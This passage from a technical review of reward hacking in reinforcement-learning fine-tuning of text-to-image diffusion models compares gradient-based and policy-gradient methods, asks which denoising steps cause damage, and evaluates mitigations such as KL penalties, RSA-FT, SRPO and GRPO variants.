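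However, a narrow spread of rewards does not show that the pictures are alike. If the generator's pictures regularly beat the comparison pictures, a confident judge will give nearly all of them a reward close to 1, however varied they are. A larger judge might also give more widely spread scores to the same pictures. Measuring the differences between several pictures made from one prompt would test the claim more directly.

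The human scores give one result per judge, so they don't show whether agreement peaked and then declined during any run. They also measure only prompt agreement, and Wu and colleagues leave aesthetics to future work. A generator could therefore score 84.8 and still have developed waxy skin or a stock style.

There is better evidence that size helps against one hack, putting misleading words in the image. Westerhoff and colleagues found that the largest LLaVA model they tested resisted such words far better than the smaller ones. But they used fixed photographs, and a generator under training could keep searching for something that fools the larger model.

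### Comparing and reasoning

Wu and colleagues also measured the effect of comparing two pictures while keeping the judge's size fixed. With an 8-billion-parameter judge, FLUX reached 70.8 when an added output layer scored each picture alone, 71.6 when the reward was the probability of "yes" for a single picture, and 73.0 when the judge compared two pictures. For Seedream, the scores were 80.7, 81.0 and 81.6.

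The quality of the comparison picture mattered more for Seedream. Using the best two of 16 candidates gave 83.6, while the worst two gave 80.6. A weak comparison picture is easy to beat, so the reward probably levels off near its maximum sooner and gives the generator less to learn from.

Training the judge on written explanations raised Seedream's score from 81.6 to 83.6. A larger vision-language model generated the explanations, for example that a dog's ears were black when the prompt asked for white. During generator training, Wu and colleagues saved computation by using the format in which "yes" or "no" comes before the explanation, and took the reward from that first word. The judge therefore did not reason before scoring, so the result supports training judges on explanations but doesn't show that reasoning before each score makes a judge harder to exploit.

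Hong and colleagues provide a small independent check of UnifiedReward, which they describe as scoring pictures through a comprehensive analysis. On their pairs of clean and damaged pictures, it usually scored the clean one higher when the scores differed, but it often gave both the same score. Its overall accuracy was slightly below that of ImageReward, an older model that scores pictures without written analysis.

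## Reward gradients compared with policy gradients

The damage a reward model does also depends on how the training algorithm uses its score. Reward backpropagation follows the gradient of the score, while policy-gradient fine-tuning uses only the score itself. Some researchers suspect that access to the gradient makes a generator more likely to exploit the reward model's flaws.

### Following the gradient

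If a sampler adds no noise after the initial draw $x_T$, the final image $x_0$ depends only on that noise, the prompt $c$ and the generator's weights $\theta$. The chain rule then gives

$$\nabla_\theta\, r(x_0,c)=\left(\frac{\partial x_0}{\partial\theta}\right)^{\!\top}\nabla_{x_0} r(x_0,c)$$

For each value in the image, the gradient $\nabla_{x_0}r$ gives how much the score would change if that value rose slightly. The matrix $\partial x_0/\partial\theta$ gives how each weight affects each of those values. Their product is the direction to move the weights to raise this image's score fastest.

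DRaFT runs the whole sampler, scores the finished image and backpropagates the gradient of the score through the denoising steps. Keeping every intermediate result from 50 steps would take too much memory, so Clark and colleagues stored only the input to each step and recomputed the rest. They also froze the original weights and trained LoRA weights, which are small matrices added to the large ones. In most runs they backpropagated through only the last step or the last few.

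The DRaFT-LV variant adds fresh noise to the finished image and repeats the last denoising step. It does this several times and sums the gradients. With two repeats, it learned about twice as fast as DRaFT-1 while using about 10% more computation. AlignProp, a separate method from the same year, also backpropagates through the sampler and cuts the gradient off after a few steps.

ReFL stops sampling early. At a randomly chosen late step $t$, it predicts the clean image in one jump:

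$$\hat x_0=\frac{x_t-\sigma_t\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c,t)}{\alpha_t}$$

Here $\epsilon_\theta$ is the network's estimate of the noise, and $\alpha_t$ and $\sigma_t$ are the proportions of image and noise in $x_t$. The reward model scores $\hat x_0$. According to *FewStepRL* (2026), ReFL differentiates only this final prediction, so the gradient passes through the reward model, the decoder and one use of the denoising network.

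### Learning from the score alone

DDPO treats denoising as a series of decisions. At each step the generator has a prompt, a step number and a noisy image $x_t$, and its decision is the next image $x_{t-1}$. The reward is zero until the image is finished. Black and colleagues estimate the gradient of the average reward as

$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}\left[r(x_0,c)\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)\right]$$

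Each step is a Gaussian draw, $x_{t-1}=\mu_\theta+\sigma_t z_t$, where $z_t$ is random noise. The gradient of its log-probability is therefore

$$\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)=\left(\frac{\partial\mu_\theta}{\partial\theta}\right)^{\!\top}\frac{z_t}{\sigma_t}$$

The policy-gradient update moves the mean of each denoising step towards the noise that the sampler drew, in proportion to the final reward. DDPO first subtracts the average reward for the prompt, so an image with a below-average reward moves the mean away from that noise.

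A second version of DDPO makes several updates from one batch of images. It multiplies each gradient term by $p_\theta/p_{\theta_{\text{old}}}$, the ratio of a denoising step's probability under the current weights to its probability under the weights that generated the image, and clips this ratio to limit each update. DPOK also uses a policy gradient, with a KL penalty and ImageReward as its reward.

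### What one image teaches

A 512 by 512 colour image contains 786,432 values. Reward backpropagation calculates how the reward changes with each of these values from a single image, whereas a policy gradient uses only one score for the whole image. If an image with a beautiful sky and a badly drawn dog scores well, the policy gradient update makes both more likely, and only further samples can separate their effects on the score.

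A simple case shows how much noisier policy gradients can be than reward gradients. Suppose a generator produces $d$ values in one step, $x=\mu+\sigma z$, and the score is linear, $r(x)=a\cdot x$. Backpropagation recovers $a$ exactly from one sample. With the average reward subtracted, the policy gradient from one sample is $(a\cdot z)\,z$, which equals $a$ only on average. Over $N$ samples its random error is about $\sqrt{d/N}$ times the length of $a$, so it takes about $d$ samples to shrink the error to the size of the gradient. Real generators change many pixels together and need far fewer samples, but their policy gradients are still noisy.

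Zhang and colleagues at Pinterest proposed that this direct access to the gradient also makes reward hacking worse. The gradient gives the pixel changes that raise the score most, including changes people wouldn't value, even if the generator has never made an image that contains them. A policy gradient can only reinforce what has already appeared in a sample.

For the same random sampler and a differentiable reward, the full backpropagated gradient and the policy gradient are both unbiased estimates of the gradient of expected reward, $\nabla_\theta J$, so they agree on average. With enough samples, a policy gradient would therefore follow the same harmful directions that exploit the score. Its noise gives some protection, because a faint pixel pattern that raises the score slightly is hard to detect among the other differences between samples. If the backpropagated gradient is truncated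 or clipped, the two no longer match exactly on average, but the incentive to exploit the score remains.

The samples also change during training, so a policy gradient can amplify a flaw that is rare and slight at first, as it probably did with the lettering above the eight turtles.

### Damage per training step

A claim that reward backpropagation causes faster reward hacking can mean that it does more damage in the same number of training steps or for the same gain in reward. The evidence on speed concerns only damage per step.

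DRaFT optimizes the aesthetic predictor's score 200 times as fast as DDPO, so it would ruin its images much earlier in training even if both methods damaged images equally at any given score. An engineer could avoid this by stopping training earlier.

The 200-fold difference comes from a task with 45 animal names and may not hold elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues at Pinterest tuned Stable Diffusion 2 on ImageReward with about 1.5 million user prompts. Their policy-gradient method converged in about 1,000 steps of 2,048 images each, and DRaFT in about 4,000 steps of 384, for totals of roughly 2 million and 1.5 million images. Training took 12.1 hours for the policy gradient and 8.4 for DRaFT. These figures measure the time until each method stopped improving, not the time to reach a fixed score, but they suggest that DRaFT's advantage is much smaller on a broad set of prompts.

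Shen and colleagues found that backpropagation methods noticeably changed FLUX.1-dev's images within 30 steps, while group-relative reinforcement learning, a form of policy-gradient training, needed more than 100.

### Damage at equal reward

To find out whether using the reward gradient itself makes hacking worse, researchers need to compare images at the same proxy reward. Zhang and colleagues, who introduced the policy-gradient method TDPO, compared AlignProp and DDPO at aesthetic scores within 0.1 of 7. AlignProp's images had a fixed painting style, while DDPO's looked like photographs, with similar sunlight and grassy backgrounds even for "shark" and "fish".

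The two methods therefore lost variety in different ways. Sample images from one random seed, without a diversity measure or human ratings, cannot show which method's loss of variety was worse. TDPO kept more variety, so policy-gradient methods also differ from one another.

The number of weight updates also matters. DDPO, which doesn't use the reward model's gradient, overoptimized more with 100 updates per epoch than with 2, even at equal training reward. One possible reason is that each of the 100 updates averaged over 128 denoising steps, compared with 6,400 in the run with 2, so each update was noisier. The learning rates also differed, at 0.0001 for 100 updates and 0.0003 for 2, so the number of updates may not fully explain the difference.

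The Pinterest experiments most directly support the idea that reward gradients make hacking worse. DRaFT and the policy gradient finished with similar ImageReward scores on the user prompts, but human raters preferred the policy-gradient images. The raters compared images for 400 prompts, with five people judging each pair. The ranks below are out of five methods.

| Method | ImageReward | Aesthetic score | Human rank | Also trained on ordinary images |
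|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned Stable Diffusion 2 | 0.170 | 5.783 | – | – |
| ReFL | 1.290 | 5.845 | 4 | yes |
| DRaFT | 0.818 | 5.645 | 3 | no |
| Policy gradient | 0.845 | 5.918 | 1 | yes |

A serious problem with the comparison is that the Pinterest researchers trained their policy-gradient method, but not DRaFT, with the standard denoising loss on existing images. They added this loss to prevent overoptimization, and when they removed it, their method's images became grainy and less realistic. They had also chosen the existing images with an aesthetic predictor, keeping only those that scored above 6, which could have helped to raise the policy gradient's aesthetic score.

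DRaFT also trained only LoRA weights and used only the last denoising step. ReFL did have the extra loss and still produced over-detailed images, but it reached a much higher ImageReward score than the policy gradient. ReFL's low human rank therefore doesn't show that its images were worse than the policy gradient's at the same score.

Shen and colleagues tuned FLUX.1-dev models on HPSv2.1, providing another comparison at nearly equal reward. The results did not favour DanceGRPO, the policy-gradient method.

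| Method | HPSv2.1 | GenEval | Excellent for realism (%) | Excellent overall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned FLUX | 0.289 | 0.678 | 8.2 | 5.3 |
| ReFL | 0.298 | 0.656 | 5.5 | 3.1 |
| DRaFT-LV | 0.296 | 0.636 | 8.3 | 4.7 |
| DanceGRPO | 0.297 | 0.585 | 5.3 | 3.7 |

DanceGRPO had the lowest GenEval score, and its human ratings were closer to ReFL's than to DRaFT-LV's. If access to the gradient were the main cause of hacking, ReFL and DRaFT-LV, the two backpropagation methods, should both have done worse than DanceGRPO. But the gains in HPSv2.1 were small, and some of the differences in ratings are slight for a test with 500 prompts. Shen and colleagues also wrote their own versions of ReFL and DRaFT-LV, which may have performed worse than the originals.

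*ImageReFL* (2025) confirms that ReFL can cause diversity to collapse. Its user study, with 20 participants and 4,800 votes, compared ReFL with modified versions of ReFL, so it gives no evidence about policy gradients.

The claim that reward gradients cause more hacking per unit of reward than policy gradients is plausible but poorly supported. The only comparison that clearly supports this claim gave the policy gradient an extra safeguard. A fair test would use the same generator, trainable weights and extra losses for both algorithms, save many checkpoints, and have people rate images from checkpoints with matching reward scores.

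### Flattening the reward

If reward gradients lead a generator towards meaningless pixel changes, developers could smooth the gradients and keep the faster training. *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* (Kim and Sim, 2026) compares reward hacking to an adversarial attack. Kim and Sim suspect that a reward model is least reliable where its score is sharp, meaning a tiny change to the image can alter it a lot.

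Their method, RSA-FT, replaces the score of an image with the lowest score among very similar images:

$$\tilde r(x,c)=\min_{\|\delta\|<\rho} r(x+\delta,c)\ \approx\ r\!\left(x-\rho\,\frac{g}{\|g\|},\,c\right),\qquad g=\nabla_x r(x,c)$$

The right-hand side approximates this minimum by taking one step of length $\rho$ in the direction that lowers the score fastest. For a small step, the result is about $r(x,c)-\rho\|g\|$. An image whose high score comes from a steep local peak therefore gets a lower reward than an image with the same score in a flatter region.

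RSA-FT applies the same idea to the generator's weights:

1. Generate an image and compute the gradient of its score with respect to the image and the weights.
2. Shift the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the score, generate the image again from the same noise, and shift the image in the same way. Both shifts have length 0.01.
3. Compute the gradient of the score for the shifted image and use it to update the original weights.

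The extra generation and backward pass roughly double the work of an update, but the reward model needs no retraining.

To test their explanation, Kim and Sim measured sharpness as the average drop in score after such a shift. As they tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on HPSv2 with DRaFT, sharpness correlated with PickScore at −0.802 and with ImageReward at −0.669. This is weak evidence of causation, because two quantities that both change steadily during training will correlate even if neither affects the other.

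The results of training with RSA-FT are more informative. The scores below are for the HPSv2 benchmark prompts, with HPSv2 as the training reward.

| Method | HPSv2.1 | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 23.57 | 20.55 | −0.069 |
| DRaFT-LV | 26.87 | 20.67 | 0.126 |
| DRaFT-LV with RSA-FT | 28.28 | 20.91 | 0.191 |
| AlignProp | 24.93 | 20.21 | 0.032 |
| AlignProp with RSA-FT | 32.02 | 21.53 | 0.528 |
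| ReFL | 34.95 | 21.96 | 0.794 |
| ReFL with RSA-FT | 35.81 | 22.13 | 0.903 |

RSA-FT raised the held-out scores in every pair. It also raised the training score, so it did not simply limit the generator's training. AlignProp, whose PickScore had fallen below the untuned generator's, improved the most. But AlignProp had also gained little on its own training reward, so RSA-FT may have partly fixed a run that was training badly. RSA-FT had a much smaller effect on ReFL.

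These figures also suggest that the gradient alone does not explain the damage. ReFL and AlignProp both use the reward model's gradient, but ReFL gained over 11 points of HPSv2.1 and its PickScore rose, while AlignProp gained less than 2 points and its PickScore fell. The damage per unit of reward must therefore also depend on other details of training.

Kim and Sim asked 17 people to compare images that the larger generators SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3 made with and without RSA-FT. The participants preferred the RSA-FT images 57% to 65% of the time for appearance and 57% to 68% for agreement with the prompt, depending on the generator and training method. Kim and Sim say the study is too small for definite conclusions. PickScore, HPSv2.1 and ImageReward may also all give higher scores to the same glossy look, and flattening a reward would not remove such a broad bias.

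### Subtracting one prompt's score from another's

SRPO, which Shen and colleagues developed at Tencent, tries to remove such broad preferences. It scores the same image against two versions of the prompt, one with words for a wanted quality and one with words for an unwanted quality. For example, one version might begin "Realistic photo" and the other "CG Render". With $f(x)$ as the image vector and $C_1$ and $C_2$ as the two text vectors, the reward is

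$$r_{\text{SRP}}(x)=f(x)\cdot C_1-f(x)\cdot C_2=f(x)\cdot(C_1-C_2)$$

If bright colours raise the image's scores for "Realistic photo" and "CG Render" equally, their effect cancels. A feature that fits "Realistic photo" better still raises the reward. The gradient therefore pushes the image towards what distinguishes the first description from the second, instead of towards everything the reward model scores highly.

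The subtraction can also cancel much of the reward for drawing the subject, because both versions of the prompt name it. Shen and colleagues offer another form, $f(x)\cdot\big((1-k)C_2+kC_1\big)$, whose weights add up to 1. It keeps the part the two text vectors share, including the subject, but also any bias in that part.

In their main experiments, they combined the relative reward with Direct-Align, which applies reward gradients at noisier denoising steps, and computed the reward and the penalty at different steps. Direct-Align with the ordinary HPSv2.1 reward made people's ratings worse. People rated 5.9% of its images excellent for realism, compared with 8.2% for untuned FLUX and 38.9% for SRPO. They rated 3.9% of images excellent overall for Direct-Align alone and 29.4% for SRPO.

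SRPO's average HPSv2.1 score was 0.289, the same as before tuning, so the training reward's usual score didn't reflect an improvement that people could easily see. GenEval fell slightly, from 0.678 to 0.665. SRPO used only 5.3 GPU-hours, compared with 16 for Direct-Align alone, so shorter training may have prevented some of the damage. The control words also targeted realism, one of the qualities the raters graded. The experiment shows that a reward gradient can greatly improve images when developers aim it at a quality people want, but it doesn't isolate how much SRPO reduces hacking.

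The method also depends on how well the reward model has learned the control words. It worked well for "painting", the most frequent word in the reward model's training prompts, but training towards "cyberpunk", a much rarer word, produced grid-like artifacts. An aesthetic predictor takes no text, so Shen and colleagues instead subtracted the score of a slightly noisy copy of the image from the score of the clean one. They report that this also reduced reward hacking.

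## Which denoising steps drive the damage

A generator runs the same network dozens of times to make one picture, and reward training can act on any of these steps. Some researchers blame the early steps for lost variety, while others find damaged texture after training the late ones. Research from 2026 instead attributes the damage to giving every step the same reward.

### What each step decides

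The first denoising steps work on almost pure noise and settle the layout and main objects. Later steps fill in texture and fine colour. Barceló, Alcázar and Tobar (2024) describe this order for faces in *Avoiding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models Fine-Tuned with Reinforcement Learning*, with the overall structure and type of hair appearing before skin texture and small details.

The reward model scores only the finished image, so DDPO gives every denoising step the same credit. An above-average score reinforces both good and bad steps, which adds noise to the updates.

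### Early steps and lost variety

Barceló and colleagues used DDPO to tune a model that generates celebrity faces without a prompt in 40 denoising steps. They began sampling with the tuned model, then switched to the untuned one after 2 to 30 steps. Most of the differences that tuning made to the final image came from the early steps. Switching halfway produced nearly the same image as using the tuned model throughout.

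This test shows that most of the change comes from the early steps, but not that the change is harmful. Hierarchical Reward Fine-tuning (HRF), a method from the same paper, tests the idea further by leaving the earliest steps out of training. It takes a finished image, adds noise back up to an intermediate step, generates several variations from there, and applies DDPO only to the remaining steps. A second version, HRF-D, automatically chooses the starting step where the reward rises most, after a deduction for moving away from the starting image.

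The table gives the average reward and the Vendi score. The Vendi score, computed from CLIP vectors, estimates how many distinct images a sample contains.

| Training reward | Measure | Untuned | DDPO | HRF | HRF-D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic predictor | Score | 5.11 | 5.55 | 5.18 | 5.41 |
| | Variety | 10.34 | 4.55 | 9.89 | 9.59 |
| Small JPEG files | File size | 17.26 | 5.30 | 8.40 | 5.20 |
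| | Variety | 10.34 | 13.04 | 11.92 | 12.80 |
| Large JPEG files | File size | 17.26 | 21.59 | 23.81 | 38.77 |
| | Variety | 10.34 | 8.63 | 9.84 | 10.30 |

On the aesthetic reward, HRF kept nearly all the variety but gained only 0.07 points, against 0.44 for DDPO, so it may have kept the variety only because it changed the model little. HRF-D is more promising, with about two thirds of DDPO's gain and a much smaller loss of variety. On the reward for small files, DDPO and HRF-D scored nearly the same, but DDPO increased variety, so there was no loss for HRF-D to prevent.

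The result for large files supports the early-step account best. HRF-D gained about five times as much reward as DDPO and kept almost all the original variety. However, the result comes from one small generator trained on a reward that measures only file size, and HRF-D's penalty for moving away from the starting image may also have helped.

### Training the last step changes the others

Tests by Clark and colleagues make it harder to attribute the damage to particular steps. The network uses the same weights at every step, so training it on one step can change what it does at the others. DRaFT-1 backpropagates the reward through only the last of 50 steps. To see where its training took effect, the researchers sampled with the original model until the last few steps, then switched on the tuned LoRA weights.

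When the researchers switched on the tuned weights partway through sampling, the weights had to act for at least 10 to 20 steps to change the images much, so training had affected more than the last step. The researchers also tried the reverse, using the tuned weights at the start and switching them off later, and found that the early part of sampling mattered too.

A generator can lose variety even when no gradient passes through its early steps. The collapse that Clark and colleagues saw with the aesthetic predictor also affected versions trained only through the last step. The early steps may still have produced the repeated layouts, even though they were not trained directly.

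Backpropagating through more denoising steps generally made training less effective. After 10,000 training steps on HPSv2, the score had risen from 0.2695 to 0.3467 with one denoising step, 0.3500 with five, 0.3431 with ten, 0.3116 with thirty and 0.3033 with all fifty. The gradients grew very large as they passed back through the sampler. Limiting their size helped the fifty-step version but didn't fully close the gap.

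Gradients through more than 30 steps were also nearly orthogonal to the last-step gradient, meaning that they pointed in almost unrelated directions. This sounds like a conflict between early and late steps, but the size of the gradients could explain it. Write the gradient through $K$ steps as $g_K=g_1+h_K$, where $g_1$ comes from the last step and $h_K$ from the others. If $h_K$ is at right angles to $g_1$, the angle $\phi$ between $g_1$ and $g_K$ satisfies

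$$\cos\phi=\frac{\|g_1\|}{\|g_K\|}$$

When $g_K$ is ten times as long as $g_1$, the angle is already about 84 degrees. The last step still contributes, but much larger contributions from other steps outweigh it.

The evidence that late-step training damages texture is mostly indirect. The Pinterest researchers got over-detailed images from DRaFT and ReFL, which fits this account because both methods act late in sampling. But both also use the reward model's gradient, so the timing may not be the cause. Training at earlier steps was also not enough to protect realism when Shen and colleagues used the ordinary HPSv2.1 reward. Direct-Align acted at earlier, noisier steps than DRaFT-LV but got lower realism ratings.

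### A separate reward for each step

Zhang and colleagues developed TDPO, short for Temporal Diffusion Policy Optimization, because they suspected that scoring only the finished image makes overfitting more likely. TDPO trains a second network, called a critic, to predict the final score from the noisy image $x_t$. The reward for a step is the difference between the actual score and this prediction:

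$$\mathcal{T}(x_t,c)=r(x_0,c)-R_\phi(x_t,c)$$

Here $R_\phi$ is the critic's prediction, and training adjusts the critic to reduce its squared error. If the final score is 6.5 and the critic predicted 6.0 at an early step and 6.4 at a late one, the early step gets a reward of 0.5 and the late step gets 0.1.

The critic is small, with five layers on top of the reward model's image encoder. TDPO updates the critic and the generator after processing each denoising step across a batch of images, for a total of 100 updates per epoch.

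Subtracting a prediction is a standard way to reduce noise in policy gradients. Because the prediction depends only on the image before the step, it doesn't change the average direction of the update, apart from the effects of clipping and reusing old samples. TDPO therefore still pushes the generator towards the same high-scoring pictures as DDPO. If TDPO causes less damage at the same reward, the reason is probably the path training takes to reach that reward.

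A second version, TDPO-R, also resets part of the critic every 10 epochs. Zhang and colleagues measured the activity of each neuron $n$ relative to the average of the $N$ neurons in its layer:

$$A_n=\frac{\mathbb{E}|a_n|}{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{m=1}^{N}\mathbb{E}|a_m|}$$

where $a_n$ is the neuron's output. They called a neuron active if $A_n$ was above zero and dormant otherwise. Earlier research on reinforcement learning had found that dormant neurons limit what a network can learn and that resetting them helps.

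In TDPO, resetting dormant neurons made overoptimization worse. Resetting every neuron worsened it less, and resetting only the active ones reduced it. Zhang and colleagues suggest that active neurons overfit to early training data and that dormant ones protect against overoptimization. But a neuron whose output is always zero contributes nothing to the prediction. A simpler explanation is that dormant neurons leave the critic with less capacity to fit the reward model's quirks, and resetting them restores that capacity. Neither explanation has been tested directly.

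In cross-reward evaluation, TDPO and TDPO-R did better than DDPO and AlignProp on all three pairs of reward models, and kept their advantage on new animals. TDPO-R also did better than TDPO with a KL penalty when both were trained on the aesthetic predictor and checked with ImageReward. How well a KL penalty works depends on its strength, which the TDPO paper's list of settings doesn't give.

Later comparisons cast doubt on TDPO's advantage. In *Do Less, Achieve More*, Yan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) also tuned Stable Diffusion on animal prompts with the aesthetic predictor. When the aesthetic score reached 7, TDPO's ImageReward score was −0.47, while DDPO's was 0.97. TDPO's images were also less varied, with an average LPIPS distance of 0.412 compared with 0.581. *Explore or Converge?*, by the same lead authors, found a smaller gap in the same direction at an aesthetic score near 6.

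Yan and colleagues got a different ranking when they trained on PickScore with a broader set of prompts, with TDPO beating DDPO on both PickScore and ImageReward. Implementation differences may explain the conflict, and Yan's group was comparing TDPO against its own competing method. Still, TDPO's protection against overoptimization does not seem reliable.

### Training only the middle steps

Yan and colleagues' AdaScope skips the early and late steps during reward training. At each step, it predicts the finished image and computes that image's CLIP similarity to the prompt. It starts training at the step where the changes in similarity become steady, and stops where the gain in reward from one step to the next levels off. On average, AdaScope trained from about step 5 to step 32.

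The researchers added AdaScope to four methods, including D3PO, which learns from preferred and rejected images. They compared each method with and without AdaScope when the aesthetic score reached 7. In the table, the first number is for training every step and the second is for training only the selected steps.

| Method | Training hours | ImageReward | Variety (LPIPS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDPO | 12.3 → 5.16 | 0.97 → 1.03 | 0.581 → 0.672 |
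| DPOK | 14.8 → 6.98 | 0.79 → 0.81 | 0.623 → 0.674 |
| D3PO | 19.7 → 13.5 | 0.89 → 0.76 | 0.620 → 0.665 |
| TDPO | 9.45 → 4.37 | −0.47 → 0.07 | 0.412 → 0.604 |

This is the most direct test of whether the choice of trained steps matters, because it changes those steps while keeping the reward fixed. Variety rose for all four methods, and also when the researchers compared them at a PickScore of 22. ImageReward improved less consistently and fell for D3PO.

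Yan and colleagues argue that early steps make training noisy and that late steps encourage reward hacking by overfitting details. Their equal-reward comparison can't separate these claims, because AdaScope removes both groups of steps at once. They also moved the start and the end separately, but reported the effect on reward and computing time, not on damage. Comparing variety and texture at the same reward between a run that omits only the early steps and one that omits only the late steps would show which omission helps. A third run with the same number of randomly chosen steps would show whether training fewer steps is enough.

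### Different goals for different stages

*Explore or Converge?* argues that repeating one reward across all steps encourages the generator to find shortcuts. Repetition alone cannot explain this, because if each of 50 steps receives the same final score, every picture's total is 50 times its score and the ranking of pictures stays the same. Repetition may still make it harder to learn which steps helped.

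The paper's method, SGPO, uses a different reward for each stage of denoising. It rewards early steps for moving away from the initial noise. Middle steps get the usual reward plus a bonus for changes that improve agreement with the prompt. In late steps, the reward falls as the predicted image moves away from what the untuned generator makes for the same prompt.

At an aesthetic score of about 6, SGPO reached 0.998 on ImageReward, compared with 0.897 for DDPO and 0.916 for the untuned generator. Its variety, measured by LPIPS, was 0.653, slightly above the untuned generator's 0.646, while DDPO's fell to 0.601. FID was 49.36 for SGPO and 95.15 for DDPO. The untuned generator has no FID entry, which suggests that its own images were the reference. If so, the late-stage penalty would lower FID almost automatically.

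These comparisons hold the reward roughly fixed, but they change the goals as well as the steps that receive the usual reward. An ablation trained on PickScore gives some idea of each goal's effect. With only the middle-stage goal, the Inception Score, which reflects both quality and variety, was 22.61. Adding the early-stage goal raised it to 23.49. Adding the late-stage goal lowered it to 22.19 but raised CLIP similarity from 0.239 to 0.244. These results fit the idea that early steps affect variety more, but the differences are small.

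*PAST*, by the same lead authors, also rewards early steps for moving away from noise. It strengthens the KL penalty as the image becomes cleaner. During training, it stops sampling once the image seems clean and matches the prompt. The paper reports up to 66.7% better computational efficiency and up to 29.5% better preference optimization. Because PAST changes the reward, the penalty and the number of steps together, these gains don't show that skipping late steps prevents damage.

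## Group-relative reinforcement learning for images and video

TDPO needs a second network to predict the score an image is likely to get. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) doesn't need this network because its baseline is the average score of several images made for the same prompt. Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO apply GRPO to flow-matching generators.

### One update, step by step

In the version that Liu and colleagues use for Flow-GRPO, training on a prompt such as "a photo of four giraffes" goes as follows:

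1. The current generator makes a group of $G$ images for the prompt. Liu and colleagues use 24.
2. The reward model gives each image a score $R_i$.
3. The group's mean is subtracted from each score, and the result is divided by the group's standard deviation. This gives the image's advantage:

$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\mathrm{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

4. Training makes the denoising steps behind images with a positive advantage more likely, and those behind images with a negative advantage less likely. All the steps of one image share its advantage.

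Like the second version of DDPO, GRPO makes several updates from each batch and clips $\rho$, the ratio of a step's new probability to its old one. The quantity to maximize is the average, over images and steps, of

$$\min\big(\rho A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_i\big)$$

minus a KL penalty. The clip function limits $\rho$ to a narrow band around 1. If an image has a positive advantage, a step stops contributing to the update once $\rho$ exceeds $1+\epsilon$. If the advantage is negative, it stops once $\rho$ falls below $1-\epsilon$.

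### Making the sampler random

A deterministic flow sampler gives GRPO too little variation to learn from. Calculating the ratio $\rho$ also requires the probability of each step, which takes a lot of computation with such a sampler.

Liu and colleagues therefore add fresh noise at every step:

$$x_{t+\Delta t}=x_t+\Big[v_\theta+\frac{\sigma_t^2}{2t}\big(x_t+(1-t)v_\theta\big)\Big]\Delta t+\sigma_t\sqrt{|\Delta t|}\;z$$

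Here $v_\theta$ is the predicted velocity, $z$ is random noise and $\sigma_t$ sets its strength. Sampling runs from $t=1$ down to $t=0$, so $\Delta t$ is negative. The second term in the brackets compensates for the added noise, so in theory the images at each noise level have the same distribution as with the deterministic sampler. With 40 steps, the random and deterministic samplers gave images that looked the same.

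Each step is now a Gaussian draw, so its probability is easy to compute. Too little noise slowed learning, while too much ruined the images and brought the reward to zero. DanceGRPO uses the same conversion but keeps the noise strength constant. It also starts all the images in a group from the same initial noise, so they can differ only through the noise added during sampling.

Liu and colleagues also made training more than four times as fast by cutting the number of denoising steps from 40 to 10. Ten-step images have blurred details and colour drift, but GRPO only needs to compare images within a group. After training, the generator uses 40 steps again.

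### What Flow-GRPO gained with and without its KL penalty

Liu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium separately on GenEval, text rendering and PickScore. Before this training, the model scored 0.63, 0.59 and 21.72 on the test prompts for these tasks. The three right-hand columns come from DrawBench, a separate set of varied prompts. DeQA measures image quality.

| Training reward | KL penalty | Score on the task | DeQA | ImageReward | PickScore |
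|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untuned) | – | – | 4.07 | 0.87 | 22.34 |
| GenEval | no | 0.95 | 2.77 | 0.44 | 21.16 |
| GenEval | yes | 0.95 | 4.01 | 1.03 | 22.37 |
| Text rendering | no | 0.93 | 3.66 | 0.58 | 21.79 |
| Text rendering | yes | 0.92 | 4.06 | 0.95 | 22.44 |
| PickScore | no | 23.41 | 4.16 | 1.24 | 23.56 |
| PickScore | yes | 23.31 | 4.22 | 1.28 | 23.53 |

The two GenEval runs reached the same score, but one generator's images were badly damaged while the other's kept nearly their original quality. An engineer could not have decided which generator to release from the GenEval score alone. The same happened with text rendering, though less severely.

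Without the penalty, training on PickScore caused a collapse in diversity, and different starting noises produced nearly identical images. The penalty kept the images varied. The table shows no harm from training without it because none of these measures compares images with one another. Liu and colleagues also suspect that the quality scores held up because PickScore overlaps with the measures they used to check quality.

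The penalty slowed training, and some prompts still led to reward hacking. The claim of "very little reward hacking" therefore applies to Flow-GRPO with a tuned KL penalty, not to GRPO on its own.

Much of the GenEval gain was real. Liu and colleagues trained a generator on 60 kinds of object, and its score on 20 other kinds rose from 0.64 to 0.90. Training on counts of two to four raised accuracy on requests for five or six objects from 0.13 to 0.48. A generator that had only learned to fool the detector on familiar prompts would be unlikely to improve this much on new ones.

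### Tiny differences at full strength

Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, small differences in score can produce advantages as large as those from big differences. Suppose four images for one prompt score 0.280, 0.281, 0.281 and 0.282. The mean is 0.281 and the standard deviation is about 0.0007, so the advantages are about −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41. Four images that score 0.20, 0.30, 0.30 and 0.40 get the same advantages, although their scores are 100 times as far apart.

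The first group's ranking may mean very little. If the scorer's error on each image has a standard deviation of 0.002, it will correctly order two images whose true scores differ by 0.001 only about 64% of the time. With a gap of 0.1 it would almost always order them correctly, but GRPO trains equally strongly on both groups.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, call this an "illusory advantage" and consider it a root cause of reward hacking. When they trained FLUX.1-dev with Flow-GRPO using HPSv2 as the reward, the score kept rising while the images became severely oversaturated from around step 160. With UnifiedReward, the images became unnaturally dark, but more slowly. HPSv2's scores varied less within each group, which is consistent with this explanation, but the two reward models differ in many other ways.

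Random scoring errors can't explain such a drift by themselves, because they favour saturated images in one group and dull ones in the next, and mostly cancel out over many prompts. A small but consistent bias adds up. Suppose a scorer adds 0.001 for slightly stronger colour. While the images in a group differ greatly in quality, this bonus rarely decides the ranking. Once training has made them almost equally good, it often does, and dividing by the group's standard deviation turns it into a full-strength update. This would also help explain why the damage tends to appear late.

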